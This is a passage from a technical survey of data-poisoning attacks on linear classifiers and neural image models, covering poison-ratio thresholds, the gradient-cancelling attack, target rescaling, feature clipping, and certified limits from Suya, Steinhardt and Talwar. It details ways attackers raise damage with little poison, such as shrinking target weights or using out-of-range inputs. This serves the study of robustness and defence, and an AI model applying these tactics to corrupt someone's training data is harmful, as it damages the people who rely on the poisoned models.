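The argument that a gap must come from waste, missed rivals or rounding does not carry over to neural networks, because it relied on averaging rivals, and the average of two good networks can be a bad one. In the tiny network from earlier that predicts y as u·v·x, the parameters u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 both give y = x, but their midpoint, u = v = 0, predicts 0 for every input. If rivals a and b were networks like these, no single rival might combine the obstacles they pose. The highest bound could then stay at 1 while the attacker needs two points, and neither a better attack nor more rivals would close the gap.

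That lower bound still assumes that training finds the global minimum. Without this assumption, comparing the target with rivals extremely close to it remains useful, because the comparison only tests whether the gradient on the mixed data is zero, as it must be for any smooth model trained to convergence. For neural networks, the gradient threshold therefore holds at any point where the gradient is zero, but the loss-comparison bound may not.

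The upper end of the range also becomes uncertain, because retraining a network on the same poison can give a different result each time, leaving no clear m to compare with b. Suya and colleagues attacked a small three-layer network on MNIST 1–7, trying to make it misread the digit 1. Preliminary results with a label-flipping attack at a poison ratio of 0.5 varied widely between runs, even when only the initial weights changed. They then fixed the initial weights and trained on all the data at once. With their greedy attack, the largest loss difference from the target model fell sharply within a few steps, but accuracy on the digit 1 dropped by less than 2% even at a ratio of 0.55. The attack needed further changes before it worked.

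*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids the question of which minimum training finds by writing the attacker's changes to the data, the steps of gradient-based training and the final test as one large optimisation problem. A solver tracks the most harmful attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the harm that any attack could do. The attack is optimal if its harm equals the limit, and the limit is valid even if the solver runs out of time before then. Both figures concern the damage possible with a given budget, not the number of points needed to produce a given model. The experiments used small datasets, on which earlier certification methods could not guarantee a single correct test prediction.

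## What happens in experiments below the threshold, and can an easier target do the same damage?

A lower bound on the number of poisoned points needed to reach one exact target model does not limit the harm that fewer points could do by producing a different model. Lu and colleagues measured this harm in 2023, on models that are small by today's standards. They ran their gradient-cancelling attack, which adjusts poisoned points to reach a given target, at poison ratios below, at and above the threshold τ.

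### How the experiments worked

The targets came from GradPC, a method Sun and colleagues published in 2020. GradPC changes a trained model's parameters directly, without poisoned data, so it shows how much harm an attacker could do by editing the model itself.

Logistic regression trained on clean data has an accuracy of 92.35% on the ten MNIST digits. GradPC lowered this by 70.87 percentage points with a change as long as the parameter vector, and a random change of the same length lowered it by 67.69 points. TGDA, an earlier poisoning attack by the same group, moved the parameters more than twice as far at a poison ratio of 0.03 but lowered accuracy by only 2.79 points.

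Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether a better attack could close this gap or whether poisoning cannot produce such models. They ran the gradient-cancelling attack on each GradPC target, retrained the model from scratch on the mixed clean and poisoned data, and measured its test accuracy.

The researchers prepared several GradPC models and kept as targets only those for which the attack, at a ratio near τ, cut its objective to less than a tenth of the starting value. The objective is half the squared length of the remaining gradient, so a target could pass with almost a third of the gradient's initial length left. This selection partly explains why the attack and target match closely at ratios near τ.

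### Two classes: a test of the proven threshold

With two classes, τ is a proven minimum poisoning ratio for reaching the exact target. Lu and colleagues first tested it on a small two-dimensional dataset based on the logical OR function, made by repeating each of four points 50 times with a little noise. They chose targets that misclassify every point. The attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy from 100% to 0% once the ratio reached τ, but not before. The remaining gradient also became much smaller at that point.

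Lu and colleagues found similar results on a synthetic dataset with 10 features and on MNIST 1–7. With more features, the attack tended to need a ratio further above τ. They attribute this mainly to the attack, which must solve a harder optimisation problem in higher dimensions.

The OR experiment also shows why the τ for one target is not the minimum poison ratio needed to do the same damage. Lu and colleagues computed τ for a grid of targets that all had 0% accuracy, and the thresholds differed. An attacker whose poison ratio is too low to reach one of these targets may be able to reach another.

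### Ten classes: a predictor, not a proven minimum

On the full MNIST data, Lu and colleagues fixed the ratio at 1 and tried several targets. When the reported τ was above 1, the remaining gradient levelled off above zero. They then fixed the target and varied the ratio. At ratios below τ, the gradient again levelled off above zero, and the further the ratio was below τ, the larger the remaining gradient.

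The paper presents these results as confirmation of the theory, but the theory does not predict all of them. The reported thresholds use the two-class constant, so the proven minimums for ten classes are about four times smaller. If a target has a reported τ of 2, its proven minimum is about 0.5, so the theorem cannot explain why the attack failed at a ratio of 1. The attack may have stalled, or the target may have violated one of the other conditions that apply with more than two classes.

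Lu and colleagues find that the two-class constant predicts their attack better than the ten-class constant. A poisoned point contributes as much as the ten-class bound allows only if all nine wrong classes have equal scores and the correct class is ahead by about 2.1. If only one wrong class scores close to the correct one, the point can contribute at most about 0.28. Poisoned points that started as ordinary digit images are probably closer to the second case, which would plausibly explain the result.

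### Most of the damage comes early

The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points. The proven minimums use the constant for the actual number of classes, which is 200 for TinyImageNet and 10 for the other datasets.

| Model and data | Reported τ | Proven minimum | Target's damage | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = reported τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.15 | 0.29 | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
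| Fully connected network, MNIST | 2.48 | 0.63 | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.98 | 0.25 | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 0.10 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

For logistic regression, poisoning at a ratio of 0.1 did 90% of the target's damage. That ratio is less than a tenth of the reported τ and about a third of the proven minimum, so no poison set of that size could have produced the target. Training produced a different model that was almost as harmful. At the same ratio, poisoning did 81% of the target's damage to the convolutional network, and at a ratio of 0.03 it did 63% to ResNet-18. The fully connected network was more resistant, suffering about half of the target's damage at 0.1 and 60% at 1.

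For example, suppose a clean set has 1,000 points, all at x = 1, of which 900 are positive and 100 negative. Logistic regression with a single slope and no penalty gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a positive label, so it always predicts positive and is right on 90% of the points. The attacker's target model gives odds of 1 to 9, so it always predicts negative and is right on 10%.

If poisoned points must also lie at x = 1, the attacker needs to add 8,000 negative points to reach this target, because the mixed data must contain nine negatives for every positive. But accuracy already falls to 10% after 801, when negatives first outnumber positives. The other 7,199 only make the model more confident in the same predictions.

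Attacks without a target can show the same pattern. Costa and colleagues searched directly for poison that raises the logistic loss on clean data, keeping all features between 0 and 1. On the Spambase spam dataset, a poison ratio of 0.05 lowered test accuracy by 26.0 points on average, and a ratio of 0.2 lowered it by 26.7. Over the same range, the total loss on the clean training data rose from about 908 to 998, so the extra poison made the predicted probabilities worse but hardly changed the predictions.

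### How much depends on unrestricted features

The large losses that Lu and colleagues report come from poisoned images whose pixel values could lie outside the range of the clean data. When they clipped the values to that range, the attack was much weaker.

| Model, MNIST | Poisoned images | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Unclipped | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
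| | Clipped | 11.28 | 26.77 | 28.99 |
| Convolutional network | Unclipped | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| | Clipped | 5.87 | 12.50 | 13.32 |

Even with as many poisoned images as clean ones, the clipped attack on logistic regression did only 41% of the target's damage. An attack that kept the images within the valid range throughout might do more damage than these figures suggest, since Lu and colleagues appear to have clipped the images after the attack had finished.

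Unclipped poison is also easier to detect when there is little of it. Lu and colleagues tried Sever, a defence that removes training points with unusual gradients. At a ratio of 0.03, it reduced the accuracy loss for logistic regression from about 23 points to 12.81. At a ratio of 1, it reduced the loss only from 67.01 points to 65.01. They also tried splitting the training data among 3,000 models that vote on each prediction. At a ratio of 0.008, this reduced the accuracy loss from 8.25 points to 4.21, but it lowered accuracy on clean data by 2.38 points.

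In a 2025 thesis, Lu tested the same attack on a linear classifier that uses features from a frozen vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. The classifier was 98.90% accurate on CIFAR-10, and reaching the target would lower this by 46.53 points. The table shows how much damage the attack did under different limits on the poison.

| What the attacker could choose | ε = 0.03 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
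| Any feature vectors | 46.51 | 46.51 |
| Any images, including invalid ones | 40.12 | 46.49 |
| Images with constraints to keep them similar to clean ones | 4.28 | 17.66 |

When the attacker could choose features freely, 3% poison did almost as much damage as the target model. The constraints on the images removed about nine tenths of that damage. For a linear learner, constraints on the poisoned points can therefore matter far more than the number of points.

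### Shrinking the target

An attacker can often make a target easier to reach without making it less harmful. Halving a linear classifier's w doesn't change its predictions if w includes the bias. For the logistic regression target on MNIST, halving w lowers the reported τ from 1.15 to 0.54. Lu and colleagues ran the attack on the original and rescaled versions of three targets.

| Model, MNIST | Target | Reported τ | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
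|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | w | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| | w/2 | 0.54 | 44.11 | 67.22 | 79.55 |
| Fully connected network | w | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| | w/2 | 1.41 | 9.29 | 11.01 | 15.33 |
| Convolutional network | w | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| | w/2 | 0.42 | 12.03 | 21.55 | 24.56 |

Halving the target increased the damage in all nine comparisons. The effect was largest for logistic regression at a ratio of 0.03, where the damage nearly doubled. At a ratio of 1, the attack did 79.55 points of damage, while the target itself would have done only 70.87, so training produced a different and more harmful model than the target.

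Scaling down w lowers the threshold τ because misclassified clean points then contribute less to the inner product of w with the gradient. With two classes, a clean point that the target misclassifies with margin −10 contributes about 10. Halving w changes the margin to −5 and the contribution to about 5. If most of the inner product comes from such points, τ falls by about half. τ approaches zero as w shrinks towards zero.

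In the earlier three-point example, the target has bias 2 ln 2 and takes two added points to reach. Dividing the bias by 1.1 lowers τ from about 0.67 to 0.51. Lu and colleagues ran their attack on both targets at a ratio of 0.52. The gradient stayed above zero at every learning rate they tried with the original target, but quickly fell to zero with the slightly smaller one. Halving the original bias to ln 2 gives the clean model, which makes the same predictions as the original target and needs no poison.

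Limits on the features can stop the minimum number of poison points from falling to zero as the target gets easier. In the example with 1,000 points at x = 1, the original target gives odds of 1 to 9 and takes 8,000 poison points. Halving its slope gives odds of 1 to 3 and takes 2,600, and halving it again takes about 1,460. However small the slope, the attacker needs more than 800 poison points to make it negative.

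If the attacker can place points anywhere, one is enough. A single negative point at x = 1,600 changes the slope to about −0.0007. The model then predicts negative for every clean point, as the original target does, but with a probability barely above 50%.

This works for other two-class targets too. With unrestricted features, no penalty and no separate bias, any ratio above τ is enough to reach a logistic target. Scaling down the target's weights brings τ as close to zero as the attacker likes without changing the predicted labels, so the attacker can copy the predictions of any linear classifier at any ratio above zero. Under these conditions, τ limits how confident the attacker can make the poisoned model at a given ratio, but not how often the model is wrong.

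The corollary by Suya and colleagues does not solve this problem because it covers only models whose loss is close to the target's at every feasible point. At a point where the target has a margin of −10, halving the target lowers the logistic loss by about 5, so the halved target usually falls outside any small tolerance.

### Can the threshold expose waste in other attacks?

In the *ICML 2023 rebuttal*, Lu and colleagues accept that an attacker who stays below the threshold τ may still cause a similar drop in accuracy. They also suggest scaling down the target when the attacker can add only a little poison.

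They argue that the threshold can still reveal when attacks without a target use more poison than they need, as in the comparison with TGDA in the previous section. A more direct test is to try to reproduce the attack's model with less poison.

Lu and colleagues tried this on the models that TGDA produced at a ratio of 1. The table compares the accuracy lost to TGDA at each ratio with the accuracy lost to the gradient-cancelling attack when it targeted TGDA's ratio-1 model.

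| Model, MNIST | Attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | TGDA | 2.79 | 4.01 | 8.97 |
| | Gradient cancelling | 2.66 | 3.39 | 5.53 |
| Fully connected network | TGDA | 1.50 | 1.72 | 5.49 |
| | Gradient cancelling | 1.39 | 1.55 | 4.99 |
| Convolutional network | TGDA | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 |
| | Gradient cancelling | 0.98 | 2.10 | 4.68 |

The gradient-cancelling attack did more damage than TGDA in only one of the nine comparisons, for the convolutional network at a ratio of 0.1, so there is little sign here that TGDA used far more poison than its models required. Changing the target made a much bigger difference. When the gradient-cancelling attack aimed at a GradPC target instead, the convolutional network lost 20.10 points at the same ratio. TGDA's main weakness was that it produced fairly harmless models, and computing τ for those models cannot reveal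 this.

### Later use of the threshold

Lu's 2025 thesis repeats the main experiments with the same thresholds and still leaves the scaling effect to future work. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses the gradient-cancelling attack as a baseline in its experiments on lowering accuracy.

Xu and colleagues tested how well τ predicts the difficulty of making a network misclassify a single CIFAR-10 image. For each of the ten true classes, they compared the easiest wrong class to induce with the hardest. The easier class had the lower average τ for every true class except dogs and horses.

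However, the differences were small compared with the variation between images. For planes, the average τ was 0.0019 for the easiest wrong class and 0.0024 for the hardest, with a standard deviation of more than 0.003 in both groups. The attack used 1% poison, far more than either average, but succeeded only 57% of the time for the hardest class. A low τ suggests that an image is easier to attack, but using several times that much poison does not guarantee success. The attack was also restricted to slightly altered, correctly labelled images, which τ does not account for.

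### Why a bound on damage is harder to prove

Proving that 100 added poison points cannot lower accuracy by 20 percentage points requires showing that they cannot produce any model that is at least that harmful. The minimum number of poison points needed to do this damage is the smallest number needed to produce any one of those models.

Finding it requires searching for both the best rival to each harmful model and the harmful model that takes the least poison. A poor choice of rival only weakens the bound, but missing the easiest harmful model makes the result false. In the example where every point lies at x = 1, someone who checked only the targets with odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 3 would conclude that the attacker needs 2,600 points, when 801 do the same damage.

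Searching over harmful models is hard because they do not form a convex set. Suppose there are two features, each always 1 or −1, where the first determines the label and the second is random noise. The models (0.1, 10) and (0.1, −10) follow the noise and are wrong about half the time, but their average, (0.1, 0), is always right. A search that moves gradually from one harmful model to another may therefore have to pass through harmless ones, and it can easily stop at a model that is easier to reach than those near it but not the easiest overall.

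Costa and colleagues instead fix the number of poisoned points and look for the greatest damage they can do, measured by the logistic loss on clean data. Proving that an attack is the best possible is difficult in this setting too.

Even an exact value for the largest possible total loss might not give a useful limit on how far accuracy can fall. Every misclassified point has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, so the number of errors is at most the largest possible total loss divided by ln 2. On Spambase, the strongest attacks reached a total loss of about 998 on roughly 1,380 clean training points. If a solver proved that no attack could exceed 998, the limit would be about 1,440 errors, more than the number of points.

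## Why can a data distribution resist every poisoning attack on a linear learner?

A limit on how much accuracy poisoning can remove has to cover the worst model that any allowed poison set can induce, not just one target model. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for such limits in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* after finding that the best known attacks barely affect linear classifiers on some benchmark datasets, even without a defence. Either those datasets resist poisoning or nobody has found the right attack yet, and running more attacks cannot settle which is true.

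### The optimal attack

Suya and colleagues define the optimal attack in two versions. In the finite-sample version, the attacker sees N clean points from a distribution and may add up to εN feasible points. The optimal poison set produces the trained model with the highest error on fresh points from the same distribution. There is no target model, so the maximum is taken over every model the attacker could induce.

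The distributional version replaces both datasets with probability distributions. The attacker chooses a distribution over feasible points and a ratio δ between 0 and ε, and the learner minimises

(expected loss on clean data) + δ × (expected loss on poison)

The optimum can be calculated exactly in simple cases with no sampling noise, but usually not for a real dataset. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that even a much narrower problem, finding the fewest label changes that alter one prediction, is NP-complete for linear classifiers, so no efficient general algorithm is known.

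Theorem 4.3 says that the two versions agree as the clean set grows, under three conditions:

- Every model's average loss on the sample is within ε′ of its expected loss.
- The loss is strongly convex with constant κ, so two models with nearly minimal loss have nearly the same parameters.
- The error rate changes by at most ρ times the distance between two parameter vectors.

With high probability, the errors caused by the two optimal attacks then differ by at most 2ρ√(ε′/κ). This bound can be loose at practical sample sizes. With ρ = 1, κ = 0.1 and a sampling error ε′ of 0.001, it allows a difference of 20 percentage points. The second condition also excludes some standard learners, such as an SVM with an unpenalised bias, because the penalty adds curvature to the objective only in the other parameters.

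Theorem 4.5 gives two conditions under which using the whole budget is never worse for the attacker than using part of it. The first is that every clean point is also a feasible poison point. Then, by the gradient argument, a model reachable at one poisoning ratio is also reachable at every larger one. The attacker can fill the unused budget with clean and poisoned points in the same proportions as the existing training data, which only multiplies the objective by a constant.

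The second condition is that the model class is convex and that, for every model, some feasible distribution has an average gradient of zero at that model. Adding points from that distribution leaves the optimality condition satisfied. As stated, the second condition fails for many penalised learners, because no data can produce a model with very large parameters. But the proof needs a zero-gradient distribution only for the model that the best attack induces.

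When either condition holds, an attack that does less damage at a higher ratio cannot be optimal.

### Two Gaussian classes on a line

Suya and colleagues derive the exact optimal attack for a one-dimensional problem with two equally common classes. Inputs in the negative class follow a normal distribution with mean γ₁, and those in the positive class follow one with a higher mean γ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. The learner minimises the hinge loss without a regularisation penalty. Its slope must be +1 or −1, but its bias can be any number. It predicts positive to the right of the boundary when the slope is +1 and to the left when the slope is −1. Poisoned inputs must lie between −u and u and may have either label.

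If u is at least 1 and the midpoint between the means is at least 1 away from both ends of the range, the attacker needs only two kinds of point, positive points at −u and negative points at u (Theorem 5.3). This is because the gradient of a point's hinge loss with respect to the bias is −1, 0 or +1, however far away the point is. Moving a misclassified point outwards therefore leaves this gradient unchanged and raises the point's loss under the correct slope. Under the reversed slope, with the boundary midway between the means, the poison points at the two ends have no loss.

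If these points give the reversed slope a lower training loss than the correct one, training flips the slope, and the error becomes Φ(d/σ), where d is half the distance between the means and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If a flip is impossible, the attacker puts all the poison at one end to shift the boundary by some distance s. The error is then the average of Φ((−d + s)/σ) and Φ((−d − s)/σ).

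In this example, the class means are −2 and 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the poison ratio is 0.03. The clean boundary is at 0 and the clean error is Φ(−2), or 2.28%.

A clean point pulls on the bias only if its margin is below 1. After a shift of s, this is true of a share Φ(s − 1) of one class and Φ(−s − 1) of the other. The boundary stops moving when the difference between their pulls balances the poison:

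½Φ(s − 1) − ½Φ(−s − 1) = 0.03

This gives s ≈ 0.124. The error rises to 3.03% in one class and falls to 1.68% in the other, for an average of 2.36%. Adding 3% poison raises the average error by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the shift corrects almost as many mistakes as it causes. A larger u does not help the attacker, since distance has no effect on the pull.

The distance u of the poisoned points does matter for flipping the slope. The expected clean hinge loss is 0.083 with the correct slope and 3.000 with the reversed one, a difference of 2.917. With half the poison at each end, a poisoned point has an average hinge loss of 1 + u under the correct model and zero under the reversed one. The slope flips when 0.03 × (1 + u) exceeds 2.917, which happens when u is above about 96.2, and the error then jumps to 97.7%.

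This calculation applies the loss-comparison bound, with the reversed model as the target and the clean model as the rival. It covers every model with a reversed slope, because changing the bias can only raise the reversed model's clean loss and the loss on a poisoned point is never negative. The attack meets the bound exactly.

The table repeats the calculation for other distributions at the same poison ratio.

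| Class means | Standard deviation | Clean error | Error after a shift | Range u needed for a flip | Error after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.012% | 98.9 | 99.997% |
| ±2 | 1 | 2.28% | 2.36% | 96.2 | 97.7% |
| ±2 | 2 | 15.87% | 15.95% | 87.8 | 84.1% |
| ±0.5 | 1 | 30.85% | 30.92% | 26.7 | 69.1% |

The range needed for a flip depends mainly on how far apart the classes are. For well-separated classes it is roughly (1 + d)/ε, so halving the poison ratio doubles the required range. Spread matters more for a shift. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the same poison moves the boundary twice as far as at 1, but the boundary crosses hardly any clean points.

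Suya and colleagues conclude that a typical distribution of this kind is more robust when u is small and the separation is large relative to the spread. But the separation also has to be large relative to the learner's margin. With means of ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the classes are 12 standard deviations apart and the clean error is practically zero. With the slope fixed at 1, though, nearly every clean point has a margin of about 0.3, so both classes pull on the bias with full strength and their pulls cancel over a wide range of boundaries. Adding 3% poison at one end moves the boundary to about 0.62 from the midpoint, past one entire class, and the error rises to 50%.

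### When the slope is free

A real SVM would choose a steeper slope for those two narrow classes. Restricting the slope to +1 and −1 also explains why the error jumps at u = 96 in the first example. If the slope can be any number, distant poison first makes it smaller.

When the means are ±2 and the poison is split equally between the two ends, the slope becomes negative once u exceeds 2/0.03, or about 67. At a slope and bias of zero, every point has a margin of 0, so it pulls on the slope in proportion to its distance from the origin. The clean points pull the slope up with an average strength of 2, and the poison pulls it down with a strength of 0.03u. This learner flips sooner than the restricted one because a slightly negative slope makes the same wrong predictions as a slope of −1 but has a much lower loss on clean data.

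Suya and colleagues leave the theory of the free slope to future work, but they tested that case on synthetic data. They drew 10,000 training points from classes with means of −10 and 0, added 3% poison as negatively labeled points at u, and trained SVMs with a free slope. As u grew, the slope shrank. Once u was large enough, test error rose gradually, and more so for classes with a wider spread.

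Another experiment fixed u at 20 and varied the spread. When the classes overlapped a lot, attacks from the literature slightly outperformed the theorem's attack. The paper attributes this to small numerical errors in the calculation. Another possible reason is that the theorem's attack is optimal only when the slope is restricted, and these SVMs were free to change it.

### A limit on damage for any distribution

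Theorem 5.7 drops the Gaussian assumption. It applies to any linear learner whose loss depends only on the margin, never increases as the margin grows, and is at least 1 on every misclassified point. Let W be the projected width of the feasible set, meaning the difference between the highest and lowest values of wᵀx over all feasible inputs, where w is the clean model's weight vector. At a poison ratio of ε, no attack can push the error above

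(clean model's expected loss on clean data) + ε × (loss at a margin of −W)

For the hinge loss, the last factor is 1 + W.

The proof compares the poisoned model with the clean one:

1. The poisoned model's error is at most its expected loss on clean data, because every mistake costs at least 1.
2. Adding ε times its loss on the poison can only raise this number, since losses are never negative.
3. The result is the objective that training minimises, so it is no higher than the clean model's objective on the same data.
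4. The clean model's loss on a poisoned point is at most the loss at a margin of −W.

If the clean model has an expected hinge loss of 0.05 and the feasible set has a width of 2, then 3% poison can raise the error to at most 0.05 + 0.03 × (1 + 2) = 14%. With a width of 100, the same formula gives a bound of 308%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%.

Class separation and spread affect the first term, the clean loss. When the classes are far apart and compact, most clean points have large margins, so this loss is small. The feasible range affects the second term.

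The fourth step requires the clean model's boundary to pass through the feasible set, so that some feasible points have positive scores and others negative. If all feasible scores lay between 10 and 12, the width would still be 2, but a point with a score of 12 and a negative label would have a hinge loss of 13, far above the 3 that the formula allows. Suya and colleagues state this condition in the proof but leave it out of the theorem because it usually holds in practice. Using the largest absolute score instead of the width makes the condition unnecessary and gives a better bound when the boundary is central. In the earlier example with a width of 2, the largest absolute score would then be 1, and using it would lower the limit from 14% to 11%.

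If training includes a penalty, the limit increases by (1 + ε) times the clean model's penalty. For logistic regression, the whole limit must also be divided by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the logistic loss is only ln 2 at a margin of 0.

Solving for ε gives the minimum poison ratio for an error of r:

ε ≥ (r − clean loss) / (loss at a margin of −W)

With a clean hinge loss of 0.05 and a width of 2, a 20% error requires a poisoning ratio of at least 0.05, and a 50% error requires at least 0.15. At a width of 100, the minimum for a 20% error falls to about 0.0015.

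This minimum, unlike the bounds in earlier sections, holds for every model with that error, because all such models have an average loss of at least r on clean data. It is in effect a loss-comparison bound that compares each of these models with the clean model.

The theorem's limit is very loose. In the first Gaussian example, with the slope restricted and u = 5, the limit is 41%, but the optimal attack reaches only 2.36%.

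### The min-max certificate

The same argument works with any comparison model in place of the clean one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already built a method for finding the best comparison model. For a model θ, let

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ at any feasible point)

Every θ gives an upper limit U, and the certificate is the lowest U that the method finds. This is a game in which the learner chooses θ to make the loss small and the attacker chooses poisoned points to make it large.

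The choice of θ can matter a lot. Suppose the slope is free, the classes have means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, u is 20, and the poison ratio is 0.03.

| Slope of the comparison model | Clean hinge loss | Largest loss at a feasible point | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.34 (the clean model) | 0.058 | 47.8 | 149% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 21 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 11 | 53% |

The clean model has the lowest clean loss but gives a useless limit, because its steep slope exaggerates the loss of distant points. A slope of about 0.5 is best.

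The limit of 53% is exact for the total training loss. If the attacker puts half the poison at each end, training produces a model with slope 0.5, bias 0 and a total loss of 0.53. But this model has the same boundary as the clean one, so its error is still 2.28%. The poison accounts for 0.33 of the loss, and most of the rest comes from clean points that the model classifies correctly with margins below 1.

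Steinhardt and colleagues designed their certificate for a defender who removes outliers before training, so their feasible set contains only points that pass the filter. They assume that the clean dataset is large enough for training and test loss to agree, and that removing a few clean outliers hardly changes the model. The certificate is therefore an approximate limit on test loss.

One algorithm finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to a poison set, takes a gradient step and repeats. Each model along the way gives an upper limit on the training loss an attack can cause, and the collected points form an actual attack. For a convex loss, the gap between the lowest limit and the training loss under this attack is at most the algorithm's average regret, meaning how much worse its models did per step than the best single model would have done. For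 gradient descent, this gap shrinks as the number of poisoned points grows.

The filter in the experiments removed points that were too far from the centre of their class, either in overall distance or along the line joining the two class centres. When the filter used the true centres, which the attacker could not influence, the worst-case training loss on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish stayed below 0.1 even with 30% poison. The IMDB film reviews were much more vulnerable, and 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%. A filter that estimates the centres from the poisoned data can be much weaker, as it was even on MNIST 1–7, because the attacker can move the centres.

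In 2023, Suya and colleagues computed a similar certificate for undefended SVMs at 3% poison. It capped test error at about 20.1% on MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% on Dogfish, while the best known attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. They suspect the true maximum is well below the certificate, because the hinge loss overstates the number of mistakes. The certificate does not rule out a much better attack on either dataset, so it does not prove that MNIST 1–7 is robust without a filter.

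### Limits based on gradients

A stronger guarantee can't count the loss on correctly classified points as damage. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, avoids this by using the gradients at the trained model instead of the size of its loss.

Talwar assumes that no input is longer than 1 and that some linear classifier separates the clean data with every point at least a distance γ from its boundary. The learner minimises the hinge loss over parameter vectors no longer than 1/γ. Scaling the separating classifier to length 1/γ gives it zero loss on clean data and at most 1 + 1/γ on any poisoned point. The loss argument from Theorem 5.7 therefore limits the error to ε(1 + 1/γ). With γ = 0.1 and 3% poison, the limit is 33%.

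Separation alone cannot guarantee much more. Talwar cites a 2011 result by Long and Servedio that, in the worst case, no learner based on a convex loss can tolerate a share of bad data larger than a constant times γ times the permitted error. This matches the loss argument up to a constant factor. Any small group of clean points far from the rest is vulnerable. If only 1% of the clean data counts against a wrong boundary, a small amount of poison can outweigh it.

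Talwar's additional condition rules out such isolated groups. We project the clean data onto any direction and multiply each value by the point's label, so that points on the correct side have positive values. For most clean points, a thin slice around the point, which Talwar calls a pancake, must contain at least a share ρ of all clean points.

Suppose the trained model misclassifies a clean point whose slice is dense. The other points in its slice are also misclassified or have margins of at most one half, so the hinge loss has its full gradient at all of them. Each contributes at least γ in the direction of the separating classifier, and no clean point contributes in the opposite direction. A poisoned point can contribute at most 1 in the opposite direction. If there are too few poisoned points, the total gradient cannot be zero, which contradicts the assumption that training has finished.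 When training stops at the length limit of 1/γ, a similar argument works with a slightly smaller contribution from each clean point.

With slices that extend at most γ/2 to either side, the model classifies every such point correctly as long as

ε < 0.87·ρ·γ

For γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, an attacker needs a poison ratio of at least about 4.3% to cause even one of these mistakes. At 3% poison, the loss argument bounded the error at 33%, but here mistakes are possible only on the few points whose slices are not dense.

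The three factors from the Gaussian example appear again. The separation is γ, ρ is high when the data are compact, and the feasible range determines how much one poisoned point can influence the model. If poisoned inputs could have length 10 while clean inputs stayed within length 1, the guarantee would fall from 4.3% to 0.43%.

Talwar proves that the density condition holds for mixtures of a few Gaussian-like clusters in high dimensions if the training set is large enough. For such data, the SVM can tolerate a much larger share of flipped labels than of arbitrary added points. An attacker who only flips labels cannot choose where the points lie. In d dimensions, these points mostly pull in different directions, which reduces their combined effect by a factor of roughly √d. If γ is at least a constant multiple of 1/√d, the SVM tolerates a fixed share of flipped labels with almost no loss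 of accuracy. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) extends the density condition to more than two classes.

A learner can also reduce the combined pull of arbitrary poison by giving suspicious points less weight. In *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, Shen (2024) chooses the weights so that the weighted data do not vary too much in any direction, which stops poisoned points from all pulling the same way. Under assumptions similar to Talwar's, the tolerated share of poison no longer shrinks with γ. The proof guarantees this only up to a share of 1/2³², about one point in four billion. Shen made little effort to improve that constant, but says the approach cannot bring it close to one half.

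## Do separation and feasible range explain which benchmarks resist poisoning?

In theory, a linear learner resists poisoning when its classes are compact and far apart and the feasible set is narrow. Suya and colleagues checked whether real datasets follow this pattern. They trained linear SVMs and logistic regression on seven two-class datasets with 3% poison and no defence.

They ran four attacks on each dataset and reported the most damaging result. The influence attack adjusts poisoned points step by step to raise the model's loss. The attack by Koh and colleagues targets decoy parameters, the min-max attack repeatedly adds the point with the highest loss, and the fourth is their own greedy attack. The four usually did similar damage to the same dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

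### Two ratios

To compare datasets, Suya and colleagues use the clean model's weight vector w and look at the score wᵀx of each point. They measure three quantities:

- the separation, which is the distance between the average scores of the two classes
- the spread, which is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, pooled over both classes
- the feasible width, called W in the previous section, which is the range of scores among feasible points

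Doubling w doubles the separation, the spread and the width of the feasible range, so the separation is divided by each of the other two to remove the effect of scale. For example, if the classes' average scores are −1 and 1, the separation is 2. With a spread of 0.4 and feasible scores from −4 to 4, separation/spread is 2/0.4 = 5 and separation/width is 2/8 = 0.25. Higher values of both ratios should mean more resistance to poisoning.

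| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Rise in error, SVM | Rise in error, logistic | Separation/spread | Separation/width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
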